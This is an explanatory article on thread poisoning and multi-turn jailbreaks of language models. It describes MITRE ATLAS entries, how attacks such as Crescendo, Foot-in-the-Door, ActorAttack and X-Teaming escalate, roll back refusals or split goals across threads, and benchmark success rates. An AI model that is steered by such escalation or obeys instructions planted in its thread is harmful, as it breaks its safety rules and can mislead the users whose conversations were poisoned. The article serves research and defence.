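# Thread-based jailbreak attacks on large language models: how they work and the evidence that they succeed

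## What a thread is and what the ATLAS entry describes

In a thread-based jailbreak attack, someone tries to change what a large language model does by shaping the conversation it reads before it answers. The model works by continuing the text it is given, and in a long chat most of that text is earlier messages, so anyone who controls some of those messages has some control over the answer. A user can steer the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages. An attacker can also forge earlier messages, so that the model reads a conversation that never took place, or plant instructions in someone else's conversation.

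Planting instructions has its own entry in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The entry is numbered AML.T0080.001 and named "Thread". MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the catalogue.

### How a conversation becomes the model's input

A thread is the stored sequence of messages in one conversation. Either the provider's server or the application that calls the model keeps it. The model itself doesn't store the messages, because its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change during a conversation. So each time the user sends a message, the application has to rebuild the model's input from the thread.

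That input usually begins with system instructions, in which the company that runs the application sets out the model's job and its limits. The user's messages and the model's own earlier replies follow in order. The input also includes tool results, which are the text that comes back when the model searches the web, opens a file or looks through a mailbox. The software labels each piece with a role (typically "system", "user", "assistant" or "tool"), marks where it starts and stops, and joins everything into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

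The labels are part of that same sequence. Developers train models to give system instructions more authority than the text of a web page, and this works to a degree, but it is a learned tendency that can fail. A database program can keep commands separate from data, whereas a language model receives both in one sequence, where only the labels and the wording distinguish an instruction from text the model should merely read.

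The model also processes the thread again at every turn, which consists of one user message and the model's reply. A sentence from the first turn can therefore affect the fiftieth reply. Providers often save the intermediate calculations for the unchanged part of the thread, which reduces computation, but the old messages can still affect the reply. A sentence stops affecting replies directly once it is no longer in the input. This can happen when the thread outgrows the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, and the application cuts the oldest messages or replaces them with a summary. The summary may still restate an old instruction.

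Some notation makes the attacks easier to compare. Write $q_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ for the model's reply, and $H_{t-1}$ for the history, meaning everything already in the thread when the user sends $q_t$. With $M$ for the model,

$$r_t \sim M(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t).$$

The symbol $\sim$ means that the model draws its reply at random from a range of possible replies, some likelier than others, so the same input can give different answers on different runs. The history and the new message together fix how likely each reply is. The model writes one token at a time, and $H_{t-1}$ enters the calculation for every one of them. Once the reply is complete, the application appends the turn:

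$$H_t = H_{t-1} \oplus (q_t, r_t),$$

where $\oplus$ just means "followed by". The starting history $H_0$ holds the system instructions. A tool result that arrives in the middle of a turn joins the history at once, before the model writes the rest of its reply.

Suppose a user writes that she is allergic to walnuts and asks for a pesto recipe ($q_1$). The model gives her one with basil and pine nuts ($r_1$). She asks for quantities for six people ($q_2$), and the model provides them ($r_2$). Then she asks what she could use instead of the nuts ($q_3$). This question does not mention the dish, the number of guests or the allergy, so the model has to get them from $H_2$. A good reply avoids walnuts and suggests a substitute such as sunflower seeds, in the right amount for six.

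The third reply can change when $H_2$ changes, even if $q_3$ stays the same. Without the sentence about the allergy, walnuts become an obvious suggestion because many cooks put them in pesto. If the model had opened a recipe website during the first turn, and the page contained a request that AI assistants recommend one brand of olive oil for the rest of the chat, the third reply might include an advertisement. In both cases, the user typed the same three messages.

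A user who steers a model over several turns chooses $q_1, q_2, \dots$ but has to work with the model's real replies. A forger replaces the real history $H$ with a false one, $H'$, which can include replies the model never wrote. Someone who plants instructions adds text to $H$ while another person keeps writing the $q$'s.

### Jailbreaks, injections and success rates

A jailbreak gets a model to produce what its safety rules forbid. Those rules come partly from training the model to refuse certain requests and partly from filters that the provider puts around it. The jailbreak entry in the July 2026 release of ATLAS (MITRE, 2026) also covers editing a model's weights to remove the refusals. Thread-based attacks work only through the text that the model reads. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user pursues the forbidden goal over several turns.

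Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, and indirect if the attacker hides them in material the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The olive-oil line in the recipe page would be an indirect injection.

The terms "jailbreak" and "injection" overlap, and writers in the field do not always separate them. "Jailbreak" refers to an outcome, a broken safety rule, while "injection" refers to how instructions reach the model. MITRE counts typing a prompt to get harmful content as direct injection, so a single message can be both. An indirect injection may involve no forbidden content. Recommending olive oil, for example, breaks no safety rule, but is harmful because of who gave the instruction.

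To measure jailbreaks, researchers collect a set of forbidden requests, run an attack on the target model (the model under attack) for each one, and hand the replies to a judge. The judge is the person or, more often in large experiments, the second language model that decides whether a reply counts as a success. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack obtained such a reply. For $N$ requests,

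$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(x_i, y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th request, $y_i$ is what the attack got out of the model, and $J$ equals 1 if the judge accepts the reply as a success and 0 if not. An attack that succeeds on 60 requests out of 200 has a rate of 30%.

This number depends on choices that have little to do with the target model. A judge that counts any reply without a refusal as a success will produce a higher rate than one that requires accurate and usable content. The interaction budget, the number of turns, retries and restarts an attack is allowed, matters as much. If one attempt succeeds 10% of the time and the attacker may make ten independent attempts at each request, the chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, so the true gain will differ, but papers that allow different budgets still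 measure different things. For planted instructions, the judge must instead check whether the model followed them.

### The entry in MITRE's catalogue

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS as a knowledge base of the tactics and techniques that adversaries use against AI systems, together with mitigations. ATLAS follows the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional hacking methods. A tactic is an attacker's purpose at some stage of an operation, such as getting into a system or stealing data. A technique is a way of achieving that purpose, and some techniques divide into sub-techniques, one of which is Thread.

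MITRE defines it as introducing malicious instructions into a chat thread to cause "behavior changes which persist for the remainder of the thread". This is thread poisoning. A thread may run over several sessions, so the change can outlast the sitting in which the attacker made it. The instructions can arrive by direct or indirect injection. MITRE's example of the direct route is an attacker who has stolen a user's API keys, the credentials that let software use a model on that user's account, and who can then send messages into any of the user's threads. (How far a stolen key reaches in practice depends on where the thread sits. Some services keep conversations on their servers. Others expect the application to send the full history with each request, and there a key alone opens no stored conversation.)

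MITRE also notes in its definition that context windows have been growing, and that a larger window keeps an old instruction in the input for longer. This follows from how an application builds $H$. A thread can also include more than one person. In MITRE's example, an agent (a model that can take actions as well as talk) works in a Slack channel, where a single malicious message from one participant can influence how the agent later treats the others. D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive methods, repeats the definition word for word under *Thread* but does not yet link the technique to any defences.

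Thread is a sub-technique of AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080), which covers any manipulation of the context a model uses in order to persistently change what the model writes or does. Although the parent technique's name mentions agents, MITRE marks both techniques as applying to generative AI in general, so they also cover ordinary chatbots.

Memory, AML.T0080.000, is Thread's sibling entry. Many chat products store a few notes about each user, such as a preferred language or a dietary restriction, and bring them into later conversations. An attacker who gets an instruction into this store can change how the model behaves in future chats. In the notation above, a poisoned memory can contaminate $H_0$ of every new thread, so opening a new chat does not remove the problem. It does for a poisoned thread, which contaminates the history of only one conversation.

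MITRE files all three under the tactic of Persistence, which means keeping a foothold through restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The label fits reasonably well, even for something as short-lived as a chat. A user who closes the application and returns to the same thread the next day reloads the planted message with everything else, and changing a password does not remove it. Prompt injection, which gets the message into the thread, has a separate entry under the tactic of Execution, where MITRE already notes that the effects of an injection can last through a session.

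MITRE created the Thread entry on 30 September 2025 and last revised it on 27 May 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the catalogue's change log, lists it among new techniques that MITRE developed that month with the security company Zenity, many of them concerning AI agents. The same release gave every technique one of three maturity levels. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research or academic settings. "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a red-team exercise, in which specialists play the attacker, or in a demonstration on a realistic system. "Realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident.

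The July 2026 ATLAS data gives Thread a maturity level of Demonstrated. This is consistent with PromptRiskDB's *Thread*, a third-party copy of the entry that lists two case studies, both exercises by security researchers (AIKatz, on desktop chat applications, and a takeover of the agent OpenClaw). A maturity level records the best kind of evidence that exists for a technique, not how often the technique works. A single convincing demonstration is enough for Demonstrated, the middle level.

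### The attacking user and the attacked user

MITRE covers multi-turn jailbreaks under LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054), a separate entry from Thread that has been in the catalogue since October 2023. That entry lists gradual escalation over several messages as one strategy, alongside role-play and disguised wording. It also differs from Thread in its tactics and maturity level. MITRE assigns it to Defense Evasion, because the attacker gets around the model's safeguards, and to Privilege Escalation, because a jailbroken model may use its tools in ways the attacker could not otherwise command. MITRE rates its maturity as Realized.

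This filing reflects a difference in who is attacking whom. In a multi-turn jailbreak, the user is the attacker, who writes every $q_t$ to get something from the model that the provider has decided to withhold. In thread poisoning, the user is often the victim, who asks ordinary questions while someone else's instruction in $H$ affects the replies, and who may have no way of noticing. In a neighbouring entry on the manipulation of chat histories, MITRE points out that chat interfaces, especially desktop ones, often load the history only once, when the user opens the conversation. If an attacker injects a message after that, it can be in the thread without appearing on the screen.

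The user is often, but not always, the victim. In the Slack case, the attacker is a legitimate user of the agent, and the victims are colleagues who share the channel. A person can also type a standing instruction at the start of their own thread and rely on it twenty messages later to get a forbidden answer. This jailbreak relies on an instruction that persists in the thread, but doesn't involve invading anyone else's thread.

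A provider can suspend a user who keeps trying to jailbreak its model, but suspending the owner of a poisoned thread would punish the wrong person. A filter that looks for forbidden content can detect a successful jailbreak but may find nothing in a thread where the planted instruction only redirects a payment or favours a product.

The two kinds of attack still belong in one account because both change $H$ so that a later message gets a reply it would not otherwise have got. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a systematic review of multi-turn jailbreaks, describes these attacks as a shift from exploiting weaknesses in single prompts to controlling the course of a whole dialogue. The review also tested what the added history has to contain. Within single conversations, attacks that deliberately organised their harmful purpose across the turns did better than matched attacks that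 mainly added more context. The length of the history therefore does not fully explain why these attacks work, at least in the settings tested. The experiments covered users who attack the model, so they do not show whether the same holds when the harmful text comes from a stranger's web page.

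## How a user steers a model over several turns

*SoK* counts an attack as a multi-turn jailbreak only if it involves at least two messages, each with a reply from the model, or several coordinated threads. It excludes single prompts that contain an invented dialogue.

A harmless example shows the usual pattern. Suppose a cinema chain runs a chatbot to promote a murder mystery set in a mountain hotel. The system instructions let the bot discuss the film but forbid it to reveal the ending, in which we learn that the night porter killed the hotel's owner to protect his sister. When one user asks for the killer's name, the bot politely refuses. A second user asks what the film is about, and the bot mentions a death and the staff's divided loyalties. She asks whose loyalties are the most interesting, and the bot picks the porter, who would do anything for his sister. She asks how his devotion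 changes during the film, and the bot replies that he grows desperate and crosses a line in the last act. She asks for more detail, and the bot describes the murder.

She never asks for the ending in her four messages. The bot introduced the porter, the sister and the crossed line in its replies, and her fourth message looks like an ordinary request for detail to anyone who hasn't read $H_3$. A real bot might well refuse the third or fourth question. Published attacks differ mostly in how they plan the messages leading to that point and in what they do after a refusal.

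### The general attack loop

*SoK* fits all these attacks into one loop. At each turn the attacker chooses or revises a strategy, sends a message, reads the reply and scores it. Let $T$ be the forbidden goal and $\sigma_t$ the strategy at turn $t$ (for the film, perhaps "approach the ending through the staff"). For an attack in a single thread, the loop comes down to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma_t &\sim \mu(\cdot \mid \sigma_{t-1}, H_{t-1}) \\
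q_t &\sim \pi(\cdot \mid T, H_{t-1}, \sigma_t) \\
r_t &\sim M(\cdot \mid H_{t-1}, q_t) \\
s_t &= J(r_t, T).
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\mu$ is the attacker's rule for choosing a strategy based on the conversation so far, and $\pi$ is the rule for turning that strategy into a message. A person, a fixed template or another language model can apply either rule. The third line is the formula for any chat reply, because the target model generates its reply just as it would in an ordinary conversation. In the last line, a judge gives the reply a score $s_t$ for how far it fulfils $T$. The attack succeeds at the first turn where $s_t$ reaches a chosen threshold, and fails if the allowed number of turns runs out first.

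In many methods, the attacker also uses the judge's score to decide what to try next, but that score can be wrong. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, used GPT-4 to judge their attack. It sometimes recognized that a reply had done the forbidden task but did not mark it as a success because the content broke safety rules, so they added a second judge to check the first one's reasoning.

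*SoK* does not specify exactly what happens after a poor score. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had to specify this step in *MT-JailBench*, where they rebuilt five published attacks from interchangeable parts. Their attacker can go on to the next turn, retry the current turn with a reworded message, restart from an earlier turn, or give up.

Attackers can retry and roll back because they can usually edit the thread. Many chat interfaces let a user change a message and resubmit it, which removes the old message and the refusal that followed. Someone who calls the model through an API and sends the whole history with each request can leave the failed turn out. The attacker keeps a record of what failed, while the target model receives a history with no refusals. The model wrote every reply in that history, but the attacker chose which ones to keep. In the film example, a user whose third question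 fails would edit it and try again, and the bot's input would not include the first attempt.

The number of turns and retries varies a good deal, even for the same attack. The automated tool that Russinovich and colleagues built allowed up to ten turns and ten rewordings per run, and they normally ran it ten times for each task. *PsychoPass* (2026), which profiles attack conversations, runs the same attack with eight turns and at most two rollbacks.

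*SoK* then sorts the attacks by the part of the loop that organises the harmful goal. An attacker can escalate the dialogue, revise the strategy, explore several branches, or split the goal across separate threads. Many methods combine two or three of these, and the boundaries between them are somewhat blurry. Two reviewers independently labelled 45 methods and agreed on 40. Most of their disagreements were about whether an attack revised its strategy during the conversation or only prepared it beforehand, and about when several branches count as a coordinated search.

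### Escalating the dialogue

In an escalating attack, each message asks for slightly more than the last, and the earlier turns make the next request look like a natural continuation.

Crescendo, an attack that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, set the pattern for much of the later work. The attacker opens with a general question about a subject near the goal, then keeps referring to the target's replies, for example by asking for more detail about "that". Russinovich and colleagues attribute the attack's success to language models' tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. Because the target supplies the sensitive material, the attacker's messages can be quite bland, and a filter that reads only those messages has little to detect. In the automated version, a second language model writes the messages, using its own earlier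 questions, the target's latest reply, short summaries of the answers and a judge's scores.

This reliance on the target's words also limits the attack. In a small test on Meta's Llama 2, Russinovich and colleagues replaced a vague reference to the previous reply with an explicit name for the sensitive thing, and the chance of success fell below 1%. Progress also faltered when the target's reply included a reminder that the subject was controversial. A recorded attack often works less well on another model, because a message that refers to "the second point" may not fit what the new model has written. The attack can also fail because the attacking model refuses to write the messages, or because a separate filter removes the finished reply, as happened in two of the manual trials on Google's Gemini.

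Li, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* that Crescendo can also drift into harmless side topics, because it chooses each message with too little regard for the overall direction of the conversation. The film user, for example, might spend four turns discussing hotel architecture. Li and colleagues present their own attack as the remedy, but their criticism is plausible because *MT-JailBench* describes Crescendo as writing messages one at a time under a fixed general strategy.

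Foot-in-the-Door plans more of the conversation in advance. In *Foot-In-The-Door* (Weng, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a helper model writes a series of requests that escalates from a harmless one to the forbidden one. The attacker sends them in order, and each accepted request stays in the history as a precedent for the next. The attack takes its name from a finding in social psychology, which *Foot In The Door* (2024) had already applied to jailbreaks. In the classic 1966 experiment, people who had agreed to display a small safe-driving sign were much more willing to accept a large, ugly one later.

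When the target refuses, the method deletes the refused message and checks the target's last reply before it. If that reply was evasive, the attacker asks the target to revise it to answer the question more fully. If it was already a full answer, the refused request was probably too big a jump, so the helper model writes one between it and the last accepted request. For example, a bot that will not explain how the porter's devotion changes might still explain how the film tests it.

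On one Llama 3 model, Foot-in-the-Door succeeded on 98% of requests with its repair steps and on 59% with gradual escalation alone. The method stalls when the gap between two requests is too large. Adding more steps helps at first, but the gains then level off and sometimes become erratic, possibly because the conversation history has grown long and complicated.

It isn't clear how far the comparison with people goes. A person who puts up a small sign may come to think of herself as someone who supports road safety. Experiments with language models show that small concessions earlier in a conversation make larger ones more likely, whether or not anything similar happens in the model. The term "foot-in-the-door" describes this pattern but doesn't explain it. Weng and colleagues describe a model as "self-corrupting" as it complies with successive requests, but they call their analysis of this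 preliminary.

Echo Chamber relies on the target's own words more than Crescendo does. In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2026), Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company NeuralTrust, begin with some fragments that only hint at the subject and others that hint at the kind of text they want. They ask the target for several continuations, pick the one closest to the goal, and then mainly ask the target to expand on parts of what it has written. In the film example, a user might offer the words "porter", "sister" and "snow", ask for five one-line teasers, choose the most revealing and request a longer version.

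During an Echo Chamber attack, the target may keep rephrasing the same safe material, or its replies may move away from the attack's goal. Alobaid and colleagues then often switch to Crescendo or a similar attack to finish. They attribute Echo Chamber's success to "consistency bias", a model's tendency to stay in line with its earlier text. But their experiments only compare whole attacks, so they don't separate the effect of that bias from the effect of requesting several answers and keeping the best.

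ActorAttack, also called ActorBreaker, dates from 2024 and approaches the goal indirectly. It borrows from actor-network theory, a school of sociology that treats people, objects and institutions as parts of one network. *Attention-Aware GNN-based Input Defense against Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (2025) describes how the attack identifies "actors" related in meaning to the forbidden subject and uses each as a clue for a different route to it. For the film, the actors could be the performer who plays the porter, the composer who scored the final scene and the novel behind the script. A question about any of them is reasonable, but the bot's answers gradually reveal the ending.

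The attacker's model also plans a chain of questions for each route, so that the last request seems to follow reasonably from the earlier ones. When the *SoK* team removed this chain, success fell sharply on all three target models. Adding more actors also raised success, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Li and colleagues note that ActorAttack writes most of its questions before the conversation starts, so an unexpected answer or a refusal partway through can leave the remaining questions out of place. Zhang and colleagues, however, list it among the attacks that rewrite a message after a refusal, so it can probably recover from some failures.

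### Revising the strategy

An escalating attack can follow the same plan throughout. Other attackers put more effort into $\mu$, the rule for choosing a plan and deciding when to abandon it.

The simplest attacker writes a fixed plan and follows it. This takes little effort and is easy to repeat, but the attacker cannot adapt when the target resists. A more flexible attacker prepares several plans and uses the judge's scores to choose among them. Another option is to have a language model read the conversation, explain what went wrong and propose a different approach.

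X-Teaming (2025) divides this last job among several cooperating models. One drafts plans, another holds the conversation, a third scores the replies, and a fourth rewrites messages that scored poorly. The target's refusals and partial answers show which approaches are failing. Against the film bot, the planner might start with a student writing an essay on plot structure. If the bot keeps refusing, the planner could switch to a parent who wants to know whether the last act is too frightening for a child.

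*SoK* tests the effect of extra planning by comparing three versions of X-Teaming. The first had one fixed plan. The second had a pool of plans and an algorithm that usually picked the one with the best record so far and occasionally tried another. The third used a language model to reason over the whole conversation. With the same number of turns and retries, the success rate rose from each version to the next on all four target models (on GPT-4o, from 54% to 64% to 82%). Each version changed several things at once, so the results support the general ranking but don't isolate the effect of any one component.

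Zhang and colleagues put these attacks into a common format, and four of their five attacks appear below.

| Attack | Source of the strategy | Time of writing the messages | Reason for changing course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Fixed in advance | During the conversation | Refusal |
| Foot-in-the-Door | Fixed in advance | Before the conversation | Refusal |
| ActorAttack | Generated by a model | Before the conversation | Refusal |
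| X-Teaming | Generated by a model | During the conversation | Judge's score |

The last column matters because a reply can be useless to the attacker without being a refusal. The bot might answer every question about the porter in generalities. An attacker who only watches for refusals will carry on, but one who tracks the score will notice that nothing is improving. If the judge wrongly scores vague text as progress, though, the attacker will continue with an approach that isn't working.

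Li and colleagues argue that even X-Teaming, despite its elaborate planning, uses only tactics that people supplied, such as role-play. Their attack, Mastermind, separates a planner that tracks the final goal from a model that writes the individual messages. A controller monitors the dialogue and can trigger a change of tactics. Mastermind also extracts the general idea behind each successful attack on a practice model and recombines those ideas against new targets.

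Zhang and colleagues found less benefit from planning. In their tests, sampling repeatedly from one fixed strategy could do about as well as inventing many different strategies, provided that the model writing the messages was good and the attacker had sensible rules for when to retry. How an attack wrote its messages explained most of the difference in performance. They then built a hybrid from parts of X-Teaming and the 2024 method Crescendo, and it did better than both on 19 of 21 target models.

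### Exploring several branches

Everything described so far can happen in one thread, where the attacker must choose a single next message. A branching attacker tries several by copying the thread after some turn and continuing each copy differently.

With $k$ numbering the copies, each branch has its own history $H_{k,t}$. The attacker also keeps shared notes $S_t$, and updates them from all the branches after every turn:

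$$r_{k,t} \sim M(\cdot \mid H_{k,t-1}, q_{k,t}), \qquad S_t = \Phi(S_{t-1}, H_{1,t}, H_{2,t}, \dots).$$

The function $\Phi$ is whatever method the attacker uses to combine the results. The attacker then uses the notes to plan the next strategy and messages. *SoK* does not count an attack without these notes as branching, because sending several unrelated prompts involves no coordination. Each copy of the target model has access only to its own branch, while the attacker learns from all of them.

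The older Tree of Attacks, or TAP, applied this idea to candidate prompts, growing a tree of variations and pruning the unpromising ones. Tempest, from 2025, applies it to conversations. It searches breadth-first, trying the alternatives at one turn before going deeper into any of them. *THRD* (2026) describes how Tempest tracks minor concessions as they build up towards a violation of the rules. A reply that refuses most of a request but lets one detail slip is a failure in a single-thread attack, but Tempest can use that detail to shape the next round of messages. If one copy of the film bot mentions the sister and another mentions the last act, the attacker can use both in the following turn.

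If an attacker tries three messages per thread at every turn and discards nothing, five turns take $3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363$ messages. Pruning to the best three threads after each turn reduces this to $3 + 4 \times 9 = 39$, but the judge may discard a slow conversation that would have succeeded two turns later. A provider may also notice or limit a burst of nearly identical threads.

Later methods combine branching with the other ideas. NEXUS, also from 2025, lays out topics as a network, much as ActorAttack does, and chooses its path based on the target's replies. People can also branch by hand, and *SoK* groups a 2024 collection of human testers' jailbreaks with these methods.

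### Splitting the goal across threads

In the remaining approach, the attacker divides the goal $T$ into parts $T_1, T_2, \dots$, pursues each part in its own thread and assembles the answers elsewhere. Each thread can be short, and the target model never has the whole goal in its input.

A user might ask the film bot in one thread which members of staff have a relative at the hotel. In a second thread, the user could ask who is missing from the breakfast scene after the murder, and in a third, which character the detective speaks to last. If all three answers include the porter, the user can make a good guess at the secret, even though no single thread reveals it.

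Splitting a goal across separate threads differs from splitting it within one conversation, which *SoK* treats as a form of escalation. Within one conversation, the pieces accumulate in $H$, so the target can help connect them, and a monitor that reads the whole thread has all the evidence. A monitor would have to link separate threads first. Branching threads also need linking, but each branch pursues the whole goal, whereas a fragment of a split goal may be entirely innocent on its own.

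*SoK* describes three attacks that split a request into parts and combine the results. Wahréus and colleagues break a request for forbidden software into separate functions, then join the code. Srivastav and Zhang use several models, some to divide the question or answer its parts and another to combine the results. Context-Fractured Decomposition targets agents that use tools and combines the pieces through files or other stored outputs.

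The target model gives only partial answers, which the attacker or the attacker's software then combines. This limits what the method can do. Some goals include a step that is harmful and forbidden however the attacker phrases it, even in a fresh thread. The partial answers may also be inconsistent, since each thread lacks the assumptions made in the others, and someone who doesn't understand the subject may be unable to spot or fix the inconsistencies.

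Splitting and branching are still uncommon in the literature. Of the 45 methods in *SoK*, eight branch and three split the goal across threads. *SoK* tested neither group because its researchers found no implementation suitable for controlled experiments, so its conclusions about detecting these attacks come from analysing how they work.

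## How often multi-turn jailbreaks succeed

Published success rates for multi-turn jailbreaks range from under 1% to over 99%. A large part of this range exists because some target models resist far better than others. Much of the rest comes from how researchers run and count the attacks, especially how many attempts they allow and what their judge accepts as a success.

Zhang and colleagues measured these effects separately in *MT-JailBench* (May 2026). They ran five attacks on 159 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful tasks for testing models. The attacks were Crescendo, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorAttack, X-Teaming and Chain of Attack. Chain of Attack drafts its messages in advance and checks after each reply whether the conversation has moved closer in meaning to the forbidden goal. If the conversation has drifted away, the attacker goes back a turn. Qwen-2.5-32B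 wrote the messages for all five attacks, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

### Foot-in-the-Door against GPT-5

The researchers first gave each attack a generous limit of 50 interactions with GPT-5 per forbidden request. An interaction is one message and its reply, and retries count toward the limit. Each conversation could last at most five turns. Foot-in-the-Door drafted three escalating series of requests, merged them into one, and had up to ten attempts to find a harmless opening that GPT-5 would accept.

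A judge adapted from the original Foot-in-the-Door work then marked the replies safe or unsafe. It counted the attack as successful on 113 of the 159 requests (71.1%).

Zhang and colleagues then ran two more judges on the same replies. One, adapted from Chain of Attack, also gives a yes-or-no verdict. The other, adapted from ActorAttack and X-Teaming, uses a scale from 1 for a refusal to 5 for a reply that does everything the forbidden request asked. A reply with only warnings or general information gets a 2, and one with plainly prohibited content that doesn't quite deliver what the user wanted gets a 4. When all three judges had to agree, the success rate fell to 12.0%, or 19 requests. Of the replies that the attack's own judge accepted, five out of every six were rejected by at least one of the other two judges.

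Suppose the film bot writes that a member of the hotel staff kills the owner out of family loyalty. A yes-or-no judge might well count this as a leak, because it is specific and concerns the ending. A judge with a five-point scale can give a score for partial progress and still withhold the top mark, because the bot hasn't named the porter.

The two yes-or-no judges gave broadly similar results on other attacks, but on Foot-in-the-Door, the judge from Chain of Attack counted less than half as many successes as Foot-in-the-Door's own judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a judge designed for one attack may fit that attack too closely and inflate its score.

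The stopping rule may also have contributed to the drop. An attack ends once its own judge marks a reply as a success, so a lenient judge can end the conversation while the reply is still weak. Another turn or two might have produced a reply that all three judges accepted. If so, the 12.0% is partly due to when Foot-in-the-Door stops, and the same escalation could succeed more often if a stricter judge decided when to stop.

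The researchers repeated the attack with a smaller budget of ten interactions, one draft series and two attempts at the opening. With the attack's own judge, the success rate fell only from 71.1% to 65.4%. With all three judges, it fell from 12.0% to 7.6%, or from 19 requests to 12. Some drop is expected because a smaller budget gives the attacker fewer chances to recover from a refusal.

But a difference of seven requests is small enough to be chance. For a success rate $p$ measured on $n$ requests, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is

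$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With $n = 159$, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points for the 12.0% rate and about 4 for the 7.6% rate, so the two ranges overlap. Results on the other target models also suggest caution. With all three judges and the smaller budget, the rate stayed at 17.6% on GPT-4o and rose from 23.3% to 28.9% on Llama 3 70B. The judges clearly affect the success rate for this attack, but the budget's effect is weak and may be partly noise.

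### How budgets and judges change the ranking

Other attacks depend much more on the budget. These are the success rates for all five against GPT-5, in per cent:

| Attack | Own judge, 50 interactions | Own judge, 10 interactions | All judges, 50 interactions | All judges, 10 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
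| X-Teaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorAttack | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

Chain of Attack ranks highest in the first column and Crescendo lowest, but in the last column X-Teaming leads and Crescendo comes second. Crescendo came first on the other three target models in this part of the study under the same strict conditions.

X-Teaming's success rate fell 24.8 points when the budget shrank because the larger budget had let it restart with up to ten different strategies. The larger budget also let ActorAttack restart with up to five actors and Chain of Attack backtrack repeatedly. Under the smaller budget, each of these three methods was limited to a single plan. Crescendo follows one fixed strategy under either budget, and its success rate hardly changed.

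Success rates for Crescendo and X-Teaming also fell less under the other judges, because both attacks already used the five-point judge, the strictest of the three.

Requiring all three judges to agree is stricter, but it doesn't guarantee a correct count. All three were GPT-4o with different instructions, so if it misjudges a technical reply once, it may well do so all three times. The requirement can also exclude real successes when just one judge is too strict. The last column is best read as a cautious count that applies the same standard to all five attacks.

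### Differences between target models

Zhang and colleagues ran Crescendo, X-Teaming and CrescendoX, their hybrid of the two, on 21 target models. They allowed five turns, 20 interactions and three retries per turn, with no restarts, and used only the five-point judge. The table gives the success rates, in per cent, for 14 of the models.

| Target model | CrescendoX | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
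| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4 | 87.4 | 96.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 88.7 | 74.2 | 62.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.7 | 65.4 | 57.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2 | 73.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 78.6 | 81.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.4 | 64.8 | 73.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 81.1 | 49.7 | 62.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.4 | 63.5 | 56.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5 | 62.9 | 40.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 56.0 | 42.1 | 37.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 52.2 | 36.5 | 39.6 |
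| GPT-5 | 38.7 | 25.2 | 32.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2 | 21.4 | 0.6 |

The same attack, with the same budget and judge, succeeded on 18.2% of requests against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 99.4% against Ministral 3 8B, where it failed on only one of 159 requests. The researchers counted successes the same way throughout, so differences in counting can't explain the gap.

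The hybrid did worse than plain Crescendo only on the two Claude models. X-Teaming almost completely failed on them, with one success in 159 against Haiku. The hybrid takes its rules for rewording and retrying from X-Teaming, and those rules may work poorly on Claude, although the experiment doesn't identify the reason. Testing a model with a single attack can therefore give a very misleading result. A tester who tried only X-Teaming on Haiku would have reported a success rate below 1%, while Crescendo, an older and simpler attack, succeeded more than a fifth of the time.

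A model's size does not reliably predict how well it resists multi-turn jailbreaks. CrescendoX succeeded more often on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 than on the 8-billion-parameter version (88.7% versus 71.1%), but less often on Nemotron 3 Super than on the smaller Nemotron 3 Nano.

The results for commercial models also reflect any safety systems around them. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI runs safety classifiers around GPT-5 and that Google filters prompts to Gemini 3 Pro. A company that lets users download a model's weights cannot impose such filters on those users. Part of the difference in results between open and closed models may therefore come from these systems rather than from the models themselves.

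### Newer models

Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, provide rates for several models from 2026. Their October paper is mainly about how much of an attack's history matters when someone replays it, but they needed baseline rates first. They gave X-Teaming and ActorAttack five turns each on 159 HarmBench requests and got these success rates, in per cent:

| Target model | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
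|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9 | 37.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9 | 11.3 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8 | 8.2 |

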